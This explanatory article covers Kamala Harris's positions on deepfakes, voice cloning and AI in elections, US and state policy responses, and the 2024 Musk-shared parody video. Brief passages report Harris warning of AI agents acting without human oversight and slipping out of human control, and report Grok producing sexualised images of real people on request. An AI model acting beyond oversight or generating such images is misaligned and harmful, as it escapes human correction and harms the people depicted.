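# Kamala Harris on deepfakes, AI in elections, and the 2024 parody video

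## What has Harris said about deepfakes, cloned voices and AI in elections?

Kamala Harris was US vice president from January 2021 to January 2025 and the Democratic candidate for president in 2024, when she lost to Donald Trump. As vice president, she often spoke for the Biden administration on artificial intelligence, and she argued that AI safety should cover AI fakes as well as bioweapons and cyberattacks. In July 2024, Elon Musk shared a parody of her campaign advertisement in which a cloned voice spoke as Harris, and her campaign responded.

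A deepfake is audio, video or an image made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. Voice cloning uses AI trained on recordings of a person to turn typed text into speech in that person's voice. Nonconsensual intimate imagery means sexual images of a person created or shared without that person's consent. It includes sexual deepfakes as well as genuine photographs, such as one a former partner posts out of spite.

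Both problems were active political issues in late 2026. Landers (2026), in *Paris Hilton pushes for law against deepfakes*, reported growing use of AI to make explicit images of people without their consent, and followed Hilton to Congress, where she was lobbying for the bipartisan DEFIANCE Act. In elections, the worry is more about trust. "When you can't tell what's legitimate, you question everything," a cybersecurity expert who works on political campaigns says in CBS News' *AI deepfakes pose risks to consumers, voters and others, security experts warn*.

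The vice presidency carries little executive power, and President Joe Biden issued the main orders on AI. Harris's part was to convene people, negotiate and speak. By her own account, she and Biden brought together computer scientists, civil rights activists, business leaders and legal scholars before generative AI (software that produces text, images or sound on request) had drawn worldwide attention. Deepfakes were already among the threats they wanted to address, along with breaches of data privacy and discrimination by algorithms. They also held long talks with the leading AI companies, which led to voluntary safety commitments. Chakravorti's *If Kamala Harris Was the Czar of Anything, It Would Be AI* describes her experience with AI as substantial but not widely known. Tech Brew's *Policymakers weigh in on the future of US AI regulation* (2025) calls her the administration's unofficial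 AI czar.

### The London speech

Harris made her case at length in *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a speech at the US embassy in London on 1 November 2023. She was due the next day at an international summit on AI safety hosted by the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak.

She began by agreeing with people who fear for human survival that AI could enable cyberattacks on an unprecedented scale and help someone formulate a bioweapon that puts millions of lives at risk. She said people call these threats existential because they could "endanger the very existence of humanity", and that they demand global action. She did not retract any of this later in the speech.

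Then she turned to harms that AI was already doing, which "to many people, also feel existential". She asked whether it is not existential for an old man when a faulty algorithm costs him his healthcare plan, for a woman when an abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfake photographs, or for a young father's family when biased facial recognition leads to his wrongful imprisonment. Finally, she asked what becomes of democracy when people cannot tell fact from fiction in a flood of AI-enabled disinformation.

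Harris used these cases to argue that the definition of AI safety must cover "the full spectrum of AI risk", meaning threats to humanity as a whole and also to individuals, communities, institutions and the most vulnerable people. In her view, AI is truly safe only if governments and companies manage all these threats.

Two of Harris's four cases involve faked or false content, but they cause harm in different ways. In one, a man has faked photographs of a woman he knows, and merely threatening to publish them gives him power over her, even though they are false. In the other, large-scale disinformation, which includes fabricated text as well as deepfakes, damages people's shared ability to find out what is true.

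Another reason to group deepfakes with bioweapons, which Harris did not give, is that both can involve the misuse of AI that works as intended. In the healthcare and facial recognition cases, the system gets the answer wrong. A deepfake generator used by an abusive partner does what its user wants, and the user means harm. The same is true of an AI system that helps plan a cyberattack or design a pathogen. Anyone who counts the pathogen as a safety problem but not the deepfake blackmail therefore has to draw the line by the size of the harm.

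Harris described several measures that day, including new tools that technology companies would build to help consumers "discern if audio and visual content is AI-generated". This was the closest she came in the speech to discussing cloned voices, which she did not mention.

Harris said the companies' voluntary commitments were only a first step, because history had shown that without regulation and strong oversight, some technology companies put profit ahead of their customers, public safety and the stability of democracies. She wanted Congress to legislate quickly. She added that existing American privacy and consumer protection laws already applied to AI companies, and she rejected the "false choice" between protecting the public and advancing innovation.

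### Is "existential" the right word?

In debates about AI risk, "existential" normally describes a threat to humanity's survival. The objection to also using it for blackmail with faked photographs is that the word would no longer help governments identify the mistakes they must not make even once. Such blackmail is terrible for the victim, but courts, friends and time can sometimes repair part of the damage, whereas extinction would leave nobody to repair anything.

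Harris's wording in London partly addresses this. She called the present harms "additional threats", said that they *feel* existential, and listed threats to humanity and threats to individuals separately in her definition. Her rhetorical questions are less careful, since they treat harms that feel existential as if they were existential.

She took the point further the next day, in *Remarks by the Vice President in an Exchange with Reporters in Bletchley* (2023). She told the press that existential threats should be defined "not only by what they may be but who they may harm", so the definition may differ depending on who is involved. On this reading, "existential" always means "existential for someone", which removes most of the blurring between a threat that could end one woman's life as she knows it and a threat that could end the species.

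This kind of definition doesn't help with ranking threats, though. A government with a limited number of engineers and investigators still has to decide how many of them work on pathogens and how many on blackmail, and Harris gave no rule for this in the speech or the press remarks. But the objection counts more against her rhetoric than against her policy, because the case for covering deepfakes in the second half of the London argument would stand without the word "existential": they were already hurting people.

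The broad definition also didn't hide her concession from the readers who care most about catastrophe. Transformer's *What Kamala Harris means for AI regulation*, published in July 2024 as she was emerging as the likely Democratic nominee, cited the London speech as a sign that she took existential risk seriously, and singled out the lines on bioweapons and cyberattacks. That is one publication's reading, but it is the opposite of what one would expect if the objection were right.

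### Disinformation and elections

The United States and Britain both expected to vote in 2024. At Bletchley Park, a reporter asked Harris how worried people should be about AI-generated disinformation in elections, and whether government and industry could do something about it together.

Harris called misinformation and disinformation one of the greatest threats to democracy. She did not claim the threat was new, but said technology had changed how fast misinformation spreads and that AI in particular can make it very hard for people to separate fact from fiction. She cited her experience as a career prosecutor and as a senator on the Intelligence Committee while it investigated Russia's interference in the 2016 presidential election. She said she knew of no clearer example of bad actors using misinformation to undermine people's confidence in democracy.

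The Russian case is good evidence that a foreign state will try to interfere, but weak evidence about AI, because the operation she described came before convincing AI fakes were easy to make. Harris remarked on how distant 2016 seemed in technological terms. She relied on reasoning to explain what AI adds, arguing that people who cannot recognise a fake have lost one of their defences against it. She was also concerned about more than changed results. She spoke repeatedly of confidence in elections and in democratic institutions, which a campaign of fakes can weaken without changing any votes.

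Another reporter asked what anyone could do in the short term, before the election. Harris answered, "We're going to do everything we can," but did not name any measures. She added that most of the heads of state she had been talking to had the same worry.

Harris said that part of the American role at the summit had been to require some appreciation of the full range of risks, and that the United States had made it a priority for civil society groups to have an equal voice there. She thought these groups mattered especially when governments were deciding what counts as a risk and who is vulnerable to it.

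### From the 2024 campaign to Seoul

AI policy was a small part of her presidential campaign. The advocacy group Center for American Progress Action quotes her pledge to "continue the commitments set forth in the 2023 AI Executive Order", which Biden had issued in the week of her London speech. The pledge covers innovation, protection for workers and consumers, and a skilled federal AI workforce. It does not mention deepfakes by name, although the order was also the basis for the tools for recognising AI-generated content that she had described in London.

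In March 2025, after leaving office, Harris spoke at HumanX, an AI conference in Las Vegas. By then her successor, JD Vance, had given a speech in Paris that deliberately played down safety. Harris repeated, almost word for word, her 2023 statement that choosing between innovation and safety was "an absolute false choice" and that the country could and must have both. She also said that the technology industry had grown so sceptical of government that some people in it wondered whether government mattered at all, and that both sides had to fix this. In another session, Tech Brew reported, Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman and co-chair of the House's bipartisan AI task force, named nonconsensual intimate imagery as an issue on which the two parties might readily agree.

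Harris's public position changed in September 2026. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had published an essay urging companies to slow the development of the most advanced systems. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that other major developers backed the call. Harris responded on X. Kalaycı (2026), in *Kamala Harris, Yapay Zeka Gelişimini Yavaşlatma Çağrısı Yaptı*, reported for the Turkish news site Haber Aktüel that she described AI as advancing at an alarming speed and supported a responsible slowdown. She praised what AI was doing for medicine but warned that without sensible safeguards it could slip out of human control altogether. She asked Congress to set up a federal oversight agency and asked Trump to seek an international treaty. The treaty would include China and cover both dangerous uses and the speed of development,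 according to a report by The Next Web summarised in Talk 650 KSTE's *Kamala Harris Calls For International AI Standards* (2026).

A month later, on 14 October, she spoke at the Asan Institute for Policy Studies in Seoul. Shim (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Kamala Harris warns window closing for AI safeguards, urges US-China cooperation*, that she named cybersecurity threats, AI-enabled weapons and systems escaping human control as three existential dangers. "My concern is that the window is shutting," she said of the chance to put safeguards in place.

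Harris posted her own text the next day as *American Leadership and the Future of Alliances* (2026), and it is more specific than the news report. She warned of bioweapons that could kill millions, cyberattacks that could paralyse financial, energy and health systems, and a loss of control in which AI agents act without human oversight. She compared the scale of the risk to that of nuclear weapons. She proposed slowing frontier development, meaning work on the most capable models, along with independent monitoring and testing, an emergency shut-off, and talks that include China.

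Neither deepfakes nor disinformation is on that list, but it would be a mistake to read much into this. She introduced the list as risks that the AI industry itself admits, and said they "include" these, which leaves room for others. The speech was about alliances, and AI was one of its three subjects. Apart from adding loss of control, the list resembles the opening of her London argument, where she also named cyberattacks and bioweapons before turning to the woman and the photographs.

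Her remedy has changed more clearly than her view of the risks. In 2023 she wanted laws that would make AI safer "without stifling innovation", and in 2026 she wanted the leading developers to slow down. She still asked for privacy and equal access to opportunity as well as security in Seoul, as she had in London. But when she told the Seoul audience about her trip to Britain three years earlier, she said she had called for international safety standards, and recalled the 30 countries that had signed up to principles on military AI and the commitments she had helped to secure from companies. She did not mention the question she had asked in Britain about deepfake photographs.

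## What did she announce against AI fakes, and what came of it?

On the day of the London speech, the White House published a list of seven measures, *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023). Four of them related to fakes: money from foundations, a call for international standards on content authentication, a hackathon against cloned-voice phone fraud, and guidance from a new US AI Safety Institute. Content authentication means technical ways of showing where a piece of media came from and whether anyone has altered it. None of the seven dealt with explicit deepfakes, even though one of Harris's main examples that day was a woman threatened with them.

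The White House presented the money and the institute, among other initiatives, as Harris's. It put the hackathon and the authentication standards lower down, under "Additional actions", as the administration's work.

### The foundations' money

Ten foundations had committed more than $200 million: the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Democracy Fund, the Ford Foundation, the Heising-Simons Foundation, the MacArthur Foundation, the Kapor Foundation, the Mozilla Foundation, Omidyar Network, the Open Society Foundations and the Wallace Global Fund. They would coordinate their giving in five areas: democracy and rights, innovation in the public interest, workers, the transparency and accountability of AI, and international rules.

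The pillar closest to deepfakes is democracy and rights, though none is specifically about them. The joint statement, MacArthur Foundation's *Philanthropies Launch New Initiative to Ensure AI Advances the Public Interest*, includes "defending free and fair elections while combating disinformation" in that pillar's work, alongside AI governance and protection for historically marginalised communities.

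The $200 million may not all have been new money. The White House called it an "unprecedented" pledge in *In Major Speech, VP Harris Outlines Administration's Vision*, but Open Society Foundations' *Open Society and Other Funders Launch New Initiative* describes it as money the ten foundations already had invested, building on years of work. The joint statement has no breakdown by foundation or by pillar, so it doesn't show what share went to fighting fakes. One member did name some recipients. *Philanthropies Launch $200 Million Initiative to Support Responsible Use and Innovation* (Cino and Perkins, 2023) reports that a Heising-Simons fund had awarded over $3 million that year to groups including the Algorithmic Justice League and the Distributed AI Research Institute. Both are better known for work on discrimination and on who controls AI than on deepfakes.

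Six of the ten (Ford, Kapor, MacArthur, Mozilla, Omidyar and Packard) joined another coalition, Humanity AI, in October 2025. MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* announced $500 million over five years from ten foundations. It did not mention the 2023 network, so Humanity AI looks more like a fresh start with many of the same members than a continuation. Associated Press' *Foundations want to curb AI developers’ influence with $500 million* (2025) reports that each member must make grants in at least one of five areas: democracy, education, artists' rights, work and personal security. Deepfakes could fit under democracy or personal security, but again they are not a separate area.

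The coalition made its first pooled grants in May 2026. It gave $8 million to 12 organisations, by the count in Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*, and set aside $10 million for an open call. Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) describes grants including $500,000 for the Pulitzer Center to help journalists report on AI, and $3 million for a programme of community discussions about AI in libraries. Some of this may help people spot fakes, but that is not the stated purpose of any grant named there.

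### How to prove that a video is genuine

The administration called on all nations to support standards that would help the public recognise both authentic government media and media made or manipulated with AI. The methods it named included digital signatures and watermarks.

To sign a video, the White House press office would first use software to run the file through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters called a hash. Even a slight change to the file produces a different hash. The software then combines the hash with a private key, a secret number that only the press office holds, to create a signature. The office publishes the signature with the video and also publishes a matching public key. To check a copy, a viewer's software computes the copy's hash and uses the public key to test whether the signature fits. If it does, the copy is identical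 to the file that the holder of the private key signed. Without the private key, a forger has no practical way to produce a signature that passes.

This proves who signed the file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that anything in the video is true. Social networks usually compress uploaded videos, which changes the file, so even an honest copy fails the check. The viewer also needs a reliable way to know that the public key belongs to the White House. Otherwise a forger could sign a fake with a different key and claim that the key was official.

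Provenance metadata is a record attached to a file that can show what camera or program produced it and how it was later edited. In the main industry standard, C2PA, software signs this record so that nobody can change it unnoticed. But the record is easy to remove, since a screenshot doesn't include it and some platforms discard metadata on upload.

A watermark is a signal placed in AI-generated media so that software can later recognise it as AI-made. It consists of changes to the picture or sound itself that are too small for people to notice, so it can survive a screenshot or some compression. Heavy editing or deliberate removal can destroy it. The bigger weakness is that a watermark exists only if the AI tool added one. Someone who runs a freely downloadable model at home can often switch watermarking off, so a missing watermark is no evidence that a recording is real.

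If a forger replaces the soundtrack of the signed White House video with a cloned voice, the file's hash changes and the original signature no longer matches. Anyone who checks the signature can tell that the video has changed, though not how. However, most people would see the video in a feed, and if their platform doesn't show signatures, the mismatch won't alert them. The forger can also delete the signature, which leaves the video unsigned like almost every other video online. Signing protects the public only once people expect every official video to be signed and their apps tell them when a signature is missing.

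The signing proposal was also limited to media produced by governments. A campaign advertisement comes from a private organisation, even when the candidate is the sitting vice president, so the original advertisement behind the July 2024 parody would have had no official signature even if every country had adopted the proposal. The other half of the proposal, on recognising AI-made media, was more relevant to a cloned voice, but it depended on the makers of voice tools.

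### What happened to the federal guidance

The AI Safety Institute was supposed to write technical guidance for regulators to use on topics including authenticating human-made content and watermarking AI-made content. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards.

Some of the work was completed. By late July 2024, NIST had sent the White House a report on tools and techniques for reducing the risks of synthetic content, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). The White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024), published that October, lists a final report from the Department of Commerce, NIST's parent department, and a NIST challenge to develop ways of detecting AI-generated content. Federal agencies were still working on tools to help Americans know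 that messages from their government were authentic. NIST released the final report to the public in November 2024. It surveyed methods that no company was required to adopt.

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. Another order that month led to a new strategy, the AI Action Plan, which the administration published in July, according to an update to *Federal Agencies Successfully Complete Actions Under President Biden’s AI Executive Order* by the auditing firm BABL AI. The plan's main proposals on deepfakes concern fake evidence in court, a much narrower problem than the one Harris had described. The institute continued under a new name, becoming the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, according to a January 2026 update to BABL AI's *U.S. Vice President Announces AI Initiatives* (2023). The update also mentions continuing international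 work on the authenticity of digital content but gives no details.

So the federal government ended up with a report, while the European Union and California passed binding rules. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output in a form that software can detect. It also requires those who use AI to make deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial, with a lighter duty for obvious satire and art. California's AI Transparency Act applies mainly to companies whose generative systems have more than a million monthly users. They must embed a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, offer users a visible label, and provide a free tool for checking whether their system made something. Both laws were generally set to take effect in August 2026, which for California was a later date that lawmakers agreed to in 2025.

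The same California amendment addresses the problem in the soundtrack example, where the viewer could not see any signature. From January 2027, it requires large platforms to check posts for provenance data and show users what they find. The American proposal of 2023 did not require this of platforms. But neither measure does much about a forger who uses a tool with no watermark and strips out the metadata.

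### The hackathon and the New Hampshire robocall

The White House planned a virtual hackathon in which teams from technology companies would compete to build AI that detects and blocks unwanted automated calls and texts, especially calls that use cloned voices to defraud old people. The software could examine the voice and data about the call, then end the call early or warn the recipient during it.

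There is no public sign that the hackathon took place. The main text of the White House's October 2024 list of accomplishments doesn't mention it, though it includes items as specific as a helpline for victims of image abuse. That is weak evidence by itself, since the list mostly covers tasks from Biden's executive order and the hackathon was not one of them. But an administration would normally want to publicise a contest with winners.

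The White House did hold a closed meeting on 31 January 2024. Anne Neuberger, the deputy national security adviser for cyber and emerging technology, led it, and the heads of two regulators attended along with academics and telecoms executives, according to AARP's *AI Voice Cloning Sparks ‘Industrial Revolution’ for Criminals*. AARP, which campaigns for older Americans, sent its fraud expert, Kathy Stokes. She described a grandmother who lost $45,000 after a caller impersonating her grandson said he had hit a pregnant woman with his car. An official told reporters the meeting's purpose was to find "viable solutions to combat AI-enabled robocalls", according to CyberScoop's *White House ramping up efforts to combat deepfakes*.

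Separately from the hackathon, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, ran a similar contest called the Voice Cloning Challenge. One of its four winners, DeFake, adds tiny distortions to a recording so that cloning software makes a poor copy of the voice.

A cloned voice had already been used in an election before the White House meeting. Shortly before New Hampshire's presidential primary on 23 January 2024, voters received automated calls in which an imitation of Biden's voice urged them not to vote in it. *Cyber Week in Review* (Duffy, 2024) reported that the state's attorney general had opened an investigation. Pindrop, a company that detects voice fraud, analysed the audio and concluded that the caller had used ElevenLabs' voice-cloning technology. ElevenLabs then suspended the creator's account, according to *AI firm ElevenLabs bans account for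 Biden audio deepfake* (Murphy, Metz and Bergen, 2024). The man who made the clone was a street magician previously known for world records in spoon bending and escaping from straitjackets. At a later U.S. Senate hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal stressed how little skill it had taken to make.

On 8 February, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone services, unanimously outlawed robocalls with AI-generated voices, according to *FCC bans AI-generated robocalls* (Swenson, 2024). The FCC could act quickly because it didn't need a new law. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 already restricted calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice" without the recipient's consent, and the commissioners decided that a cloned voice is artificial.

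Steven Kramer, a Democratic political consultant from Louisiana, was behind the calls. By June 2024 he was under indictment and the FCC had proposed fining him $6 million, according to Shepardson, in *FCC chair asks telecoms to detail efforts*. The FCC confirmed the fine that September, but a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of all criminal charges in June 2025.

The ruling lets regulators punish offenders, but it helps the grandmother less, because a criminal already committing fraud has little reason to worry about one more offence. The hackathon was meant to solve the problem of stopping the call in progress. The FCC also proposed requiring callers to disclose their use of AI, according to ExecutiveGov's *FCC Holds Public Consultation on Proposed Robocall, Robotext Rules*. That requirement might work on political campaigns, but it has the same weakness against criminals. These measures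 apply to calls and texts, so the ruling doesn't cover someone who puts a cloned voice in an online video.

### Intimate deepfakes, the harm missing from the list

The following year, in 2024, the White House's Gender Policy Council and Office of Science and Technology Policy called on technology companies to act against image-based sexual abuse, including AI-made images. In its July 2024 fact sheet, the White House wrote that this call "flowed from" Harris's remarks in London. By October, AI developers and data providers had voluntarily committed to curbing the creation of such material, the Justice Department had funded a round-the-clock helpline for victims, and the Education Department had clarified that schools' duties under Title IX, the law against sex discrimination in education, may extend to AI-generated abuse online. The White House again credited the vice president's leadership.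 Harris was running for president when it made both statements, so it had an obvious motive to be generous with the credit. But her speech did come first, and it included the example of the woman and the photographs.

A federal law came only after Harris had left office, when Trump signed the Take It Down Act in May 2025. The act makes it a crime to knowingly publish nonconsensual intimate images, whether real or realistic AI fakes. It also bans threatening to publish them in order to intimidate or coerce someone, which is nearly the situation Harris described in London.

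The Act's other half applies to platforms, which had a year to prepare. Once a victim sends a valid request, a platform has 48 hours to remove the image and any identical copies it knows of. This rule applies broadly to websites and apps that host material from their users, according to the law firm Orrick's guide *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). The FTC reminded businesses in *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026) that the penalty is up to $53,088 per violation. If each ignored request counts as one violation, a platform that ignored a thousand of them could owe $53 million. This gives platforms a strong reason to remove material before checking whether the request is valid. Before the Act passed, civil liberties groups had warned that people would use false requests to remove lawful material.

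The FTC (2026) began enforcing the platform rules on 19 May 2026, when it opened a website for complaints. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had written to 15 large companies the week before, including Meta, TikTok and X, and he credited the first lady, Melania Trump, with the law. The agency then sent warnings to a dozen "nudify" sites, which use AI to undress people in photographs, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites to comply* (2026). The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) was still inviting complaints in September, but the agency does not appear to have sued a platform under the Act.

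Criminal enforcement has gone further. The first person convicted under the Act was a 37-year-old man from Columbus, Ohio, who used more than 120 AI platforms and models, according to Developments Today's *A federal anti-deepfake regime is moving from statute to platform enforcement*. In June 2026 the Justice Department seized web domains that it said had carried forged sexual images of women, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026).

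The Take It Down Act deals with publishing images and largely doesn't regulate the tools that make them. That gap became obvious around New Year 2026, when Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, was producing images of real people, including children, in bikinis or otherwise stripped down at users' request. Police have since arrested several people for using Grok to make child sexual abuse material, and a number of people are suing xAI, according to the blog Techdirt. But the Act probably doesn't cover a bikini picture of an adult, because its definition of an intimate image requires nudity or sexual conduct.

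Minnesota has tried to target the tools by banning "nudification" technology, and xAI sued in July 2026 to block the ban as unconstitutional. Masnick, who has no sympathy for Musk or the apps, thinks xAI is right about the law, which he calls badly drafted and far too broad.

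## What was the July 2024 video, and did Musk's post break X's rules?

Joe Biden left the presidential race on 21 July 2024 and endorsed Harris, and her campaign released its first advertisement on 25 July. The next day Christopher Kohls, a conservative YouTuber who goes by Mr Reagan, posted his own version using a clone of Harris's voice. He titled it "Kamala Harris Campaign Ad PARODY", according to the *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024), a ruling by the US District Court for the Eastern District of California in a lawsuit he later brought. He had 360,000 YouTube subscribers and roughly 80,000 followers on X.

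Kohls kept the "Harris for President" branding and many of the ad's images, added genuine clips of Harris from other occasions, and replaced the narration, so any deception was mostly in the audio. In his version, she says she is the candidate "because Joe Biden finally exposed his senility at the debate". She calls herself "the ultimate diversity hire" and says that anyone who criticises her is both sexist and racist. ABC10, a Sacramento television station, also quoted her as saying that the first rule she supposedly learned from Biden was to "carefully hide your total incompetence".

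Elon Musk, who owns X, shared the video that evening with the words "This is amazing" and a laughing emoji, but did not mention that it was a parody. *Elon Musk shares video with AI-generated voice of Kamala Harris* (Swenson, 2024) pointed out that users who knew the platform well could click through to Kohls's post and find the disclosure, but nothing in Musk's caption told them to. By Monday 29 July, Musk's unlabelled post had almost 130 million views and Kohls's labelled one had 14.4 million, according to Quartz. A view on X only means that the post appeared on someone's screen, so the number of people who watched the video may be much lower.

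Late on Sunday, Musk pinned Kohls's original post to his profile and argued with a pun that parody is not a crime, according to ABC News' *A parody ad shared by Elon Musk clones Kamala Harris' voice*. By then California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had promised a law against such videos. Harris campaign spokeswoman Mia Ehrenberg told the Associated Press that Americans wanted the real freedom, opportunity and security Harris was offering, "not the fake, manipulated lies of Elon Musk and Donald Trump". Musk had endorsed Trump earlier that month.

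Harris doesn't seem to have commented publicly on the video, but she criticizes Musk in her 2025 memoir, *107 Days*. Sharma (2025), in *'Musk's millions were deciding factor'*, quotes a passage in which she takes a Silicon Valley donor aside on 11 August 2024 and tells him, "I'm concerned about Musk." She wanted to know that technology people who supported democracy were putting money into fighting disinformation. In another passage, she complains that Musk attacked her with "insults and fake images", citing an AI-generated picture of her in a cap with a hammer and sickle. The passages Sharma quotes don't mention the July video.

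### X's three tests

X's *Synthetic and manipulated media policy* (2023), the rule in force at the time, banned faked or misleadingly presented posts that "may deceive or confuse people and lead to harm". The media had to be either "significantly and deceptively altered, manipulated, or fabricated" or shared "in a deceptive manner or with false context", and it also had to be likely to cause "widespread confusion on public issues", affect public safety or cause serious harm. Further down, however, X wrote as though it would act only on posts that met all three conditions. The difference matters because Musk's best defence concerns how he shared the video.

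The video counts as altered. X's signs of manipulation included "overdubbed audio" and the use of AI to simulate a real person, and Kohls confirmed that he had used AI. The signs X listed all concern what someone did to the media, not the maker's intentions. This weakens any objection Kohls might make to the word "deceptively" because he had announced the joke.

It is harder to say whether Musk shared the video deceptively. He never claimed it was real. X promised not to act against commentary or opinions that made no misleading claim about the media, and "This is amazing" is an opinion. The laughing emoji also suggests a joke. But X also considered whether the context "could result in confusion" about the nature or origin of the media. The video's maker had labelled it, and Musk showed it to a much larger audience without the label. Leaving out context is milder than making something up,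 but it could have confused people in the same way.

The video has little to do with the serious harms X listed, which included mass violence, stalking and voter suppression. The remaining possible harm is widespread confusion on a public issue, which X usually handled by labeling a post and reducing its reach.

### Was the joke obvious?

Kohls argued that his video was obviously a parody with or without a label. The conservative law blog Legal Insurrection agreed, arguing in *California’s Crackdown On AI-Generated Political Parody Is Unconstitutional, Lawsuit Says* that the lines themselves show it is a spoof. They have a point. The first sentence mentions the senility of the president Harris serves, and no candidate would open a campaign that way. The voice also says "Democrat candidate", a form that Republicans like and Democrats avoid.

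Rob Weissman, co-president of the advocacy group Public Citizen, thought the video would fool most people. He told the Associated Press that the quality was good enough and that the lines fitted things people were already saying about Harris. Hany Farid, who studies digital forensics at the University of California, Berkeley, thought most people would not believe it was her voice. Neither had survey data. ABC10 found commenters asking whether the video was real, so it confused at least some people.

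A brief from the defenders' own side provides better evidence against them. Alliance Defending Freedom and Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute filed the *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment Against AB 2839* (2025) on behalf of Kohls and the Babylon Bee, a satirical news site. The lawyers wrote that many readers had mistaken the Bee's articles for news. Trump once shared its story about Twitter shutting down its network to protect Biden, apparently believing it. *USA Today* consulted 15 sources before concluding that an article about a court overturning the death of Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the late Supreme Court justice, was satire. The lawyers used these examples to show how much satire a labelling law would cover, but the examples also show that an absurd premise does not keep everyone from being misled.

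Probably a minority of viewers took the video for real, but this is my guess, and everyone else was also guessing in July 2024.

Musk's post had almost 130 million views, so even if only a small minority of viewers were confused, that could be a lot of people. X never defined how much confusion counted as "widespread".

X's exception for satire didn't mention labels either. It allowed memes and satire "provided these do not cause significant confusion about the authenticity of the media". The exception depended on how people understood a post, so Musk could rely on it without writing the word "parody", though leaving the word out made confusion more likely.

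Several commentators were more certain. Campaigners told the news agency AFP that Musk had broken X's policy, according to Jamaica Observer's *Musk faces criticism over deepfake Kamala Harris video* (2024). The Council on Foreign Relations' *Deepfake of Kamala Harris Reups Questions on Tech’s Self-Regulation* called the post an ostensible violation because Musk had neither disclosed the AI audio nor labelled the parody. But the policy had no general requirement to do either. Going by its wording, the post probably warranted a label rather than removal. Whether it broke the rule outright depends on how much confusion it caused, which nobody measured.

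The Council's broader complaint, that technology companies can't reliably regulate themselves, is stronger. X's policy mostly set out what the company "may" do, and Musk owned the company. Even if his post had clearly broken the rules, someone who worked for him would have had to put a warning on it. Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat from Minnesota, said that leaving the post unlabelled would unleash an election season of altered content "with no limits, regardless of party".

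### What the platforms did, and their rules since

X had not labeled Musk's post by Monday morning. Some users proposed a Community Note, a correction written by volunteers that X displays only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Such agreement is hard to reach on a video about a presidential candidate, and no note had appeared when the Associated Press updated its report that day.

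YouTube did label Kohls's original video, with a notice that "sound or visuals were significantly edited or digitally generated". YouTube requires creators to disclose realistic altered or synthetic content and can suspend those who don't. The notice didn't specify that the voice was fake, but viewers could tell from the title that the video was a parody.

X has since merged its rule on manipulated media into a broader policy, X's *Authenticity* (2025). In X's *California Terms of Service Report*, the company said the merger did not change its policy language. But the April 2025 text differs from the 2023 text in ways that would have helped Musk. It bans manipulated media that someone shares "as authentic", and his caption did not quite present the video that way. It no longer names satire as an exception, but it allows people to share manipulated media "in non-deceptive ways". It also no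 longer lists labels as a penalty.

In March 2026 X added a much narrower disclosure rule, which covers only AI-generated videos of armed conflict and so doesn't apply to a campaign parody. Creators who earn money from X lose that income for 90 days if they post such a video without disclosing that it's AI-generated, and permanently if they do it again, according to Engadget's *X to require AI labels on armed conflict videos from paid creators*.

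Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, moved towards labelling AI-made or manipulated content. In July 2024 it stopped removing such content solely under its manipulated video policy, according to a comparison of platform rules by EU DisinfoLab (2023, later updated). Meta still removes such content if it breaks another rule.

### The real crowd that Trump called fake

On 11 August 2024, the day Harris spoke to the donor about Musk, Trump claimed that she had used AI to fake a photograph of her supporters at Detroit's airport. The picture was from four days earlier. Trump wrote on Truth Social, his social network, that nobody had been there, and that she should be disqualified because creating a fake image was election interference. Thousands of people had been there, and news organisations had filmed and photographed them. Farid examined the picture and found no evidence that AI had been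 used to generate or alter it.

Once people know that convincing fakes exist, a politician can benefit by dismissing real evidence as fake. Researchers call this benefit the "liar's dividend." *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* (Ching, Twomey and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study of Twitter posts about the war in Ukraine, in which the most common deepfake-related misinformation was people calling real media fake. Nate Persily, a law professor at Stanford, told Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, that he considers this a bigger danger than people falling for fakes. Many other cameras in Detroit recorded evidence that Trump was wrong, but a politician caught on a single phone recording could deny it more easily.

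### Do political deepfakes work, and do labels help?

Ching and colleagues searched five databases for experiments and surveys on how deepfakes affect beliefs, memories and behaviour. Of 2,004 papers, 22 qualified, and their results were inconclusive on whether deepfakes are unusually persuasive. Many of the experiments didn't compare deepfakes with alternatives such as the same false claim in writing, so they couldn't show what the video added. The search ended in April 2024, three months before Kohls posted his parody.

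Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) studied what happens when people know that a video is fake in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*. In the second of their three experiments, 275 Americans watched a one-minute video of an invented local official, John Carter, in a bar. He admitted to taking a bribe in most versions, but in a control version noise from a slot machine covered the confession. Participants then rated his guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty).

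The control group rated Carter −0.29 on average. People who saw the deepfake without a warning rated him 2.14, and people warned beforehand that this particular video was a deepfake rated him 0.62. The warning therefore removed about three-fifths of the video's effect. Across the experiments, most participants who received a specific warning still relied on the fake confession, including people who said they believed the warning.

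In the same experiment, a general warning that deepfakes exist made people trust a real video less, which bears on the Detroit photograph. Among participants who saw a genuine recording of an actor playing Carter, the warning lowered the average rating of his guilt from 2.18 to 1.49.

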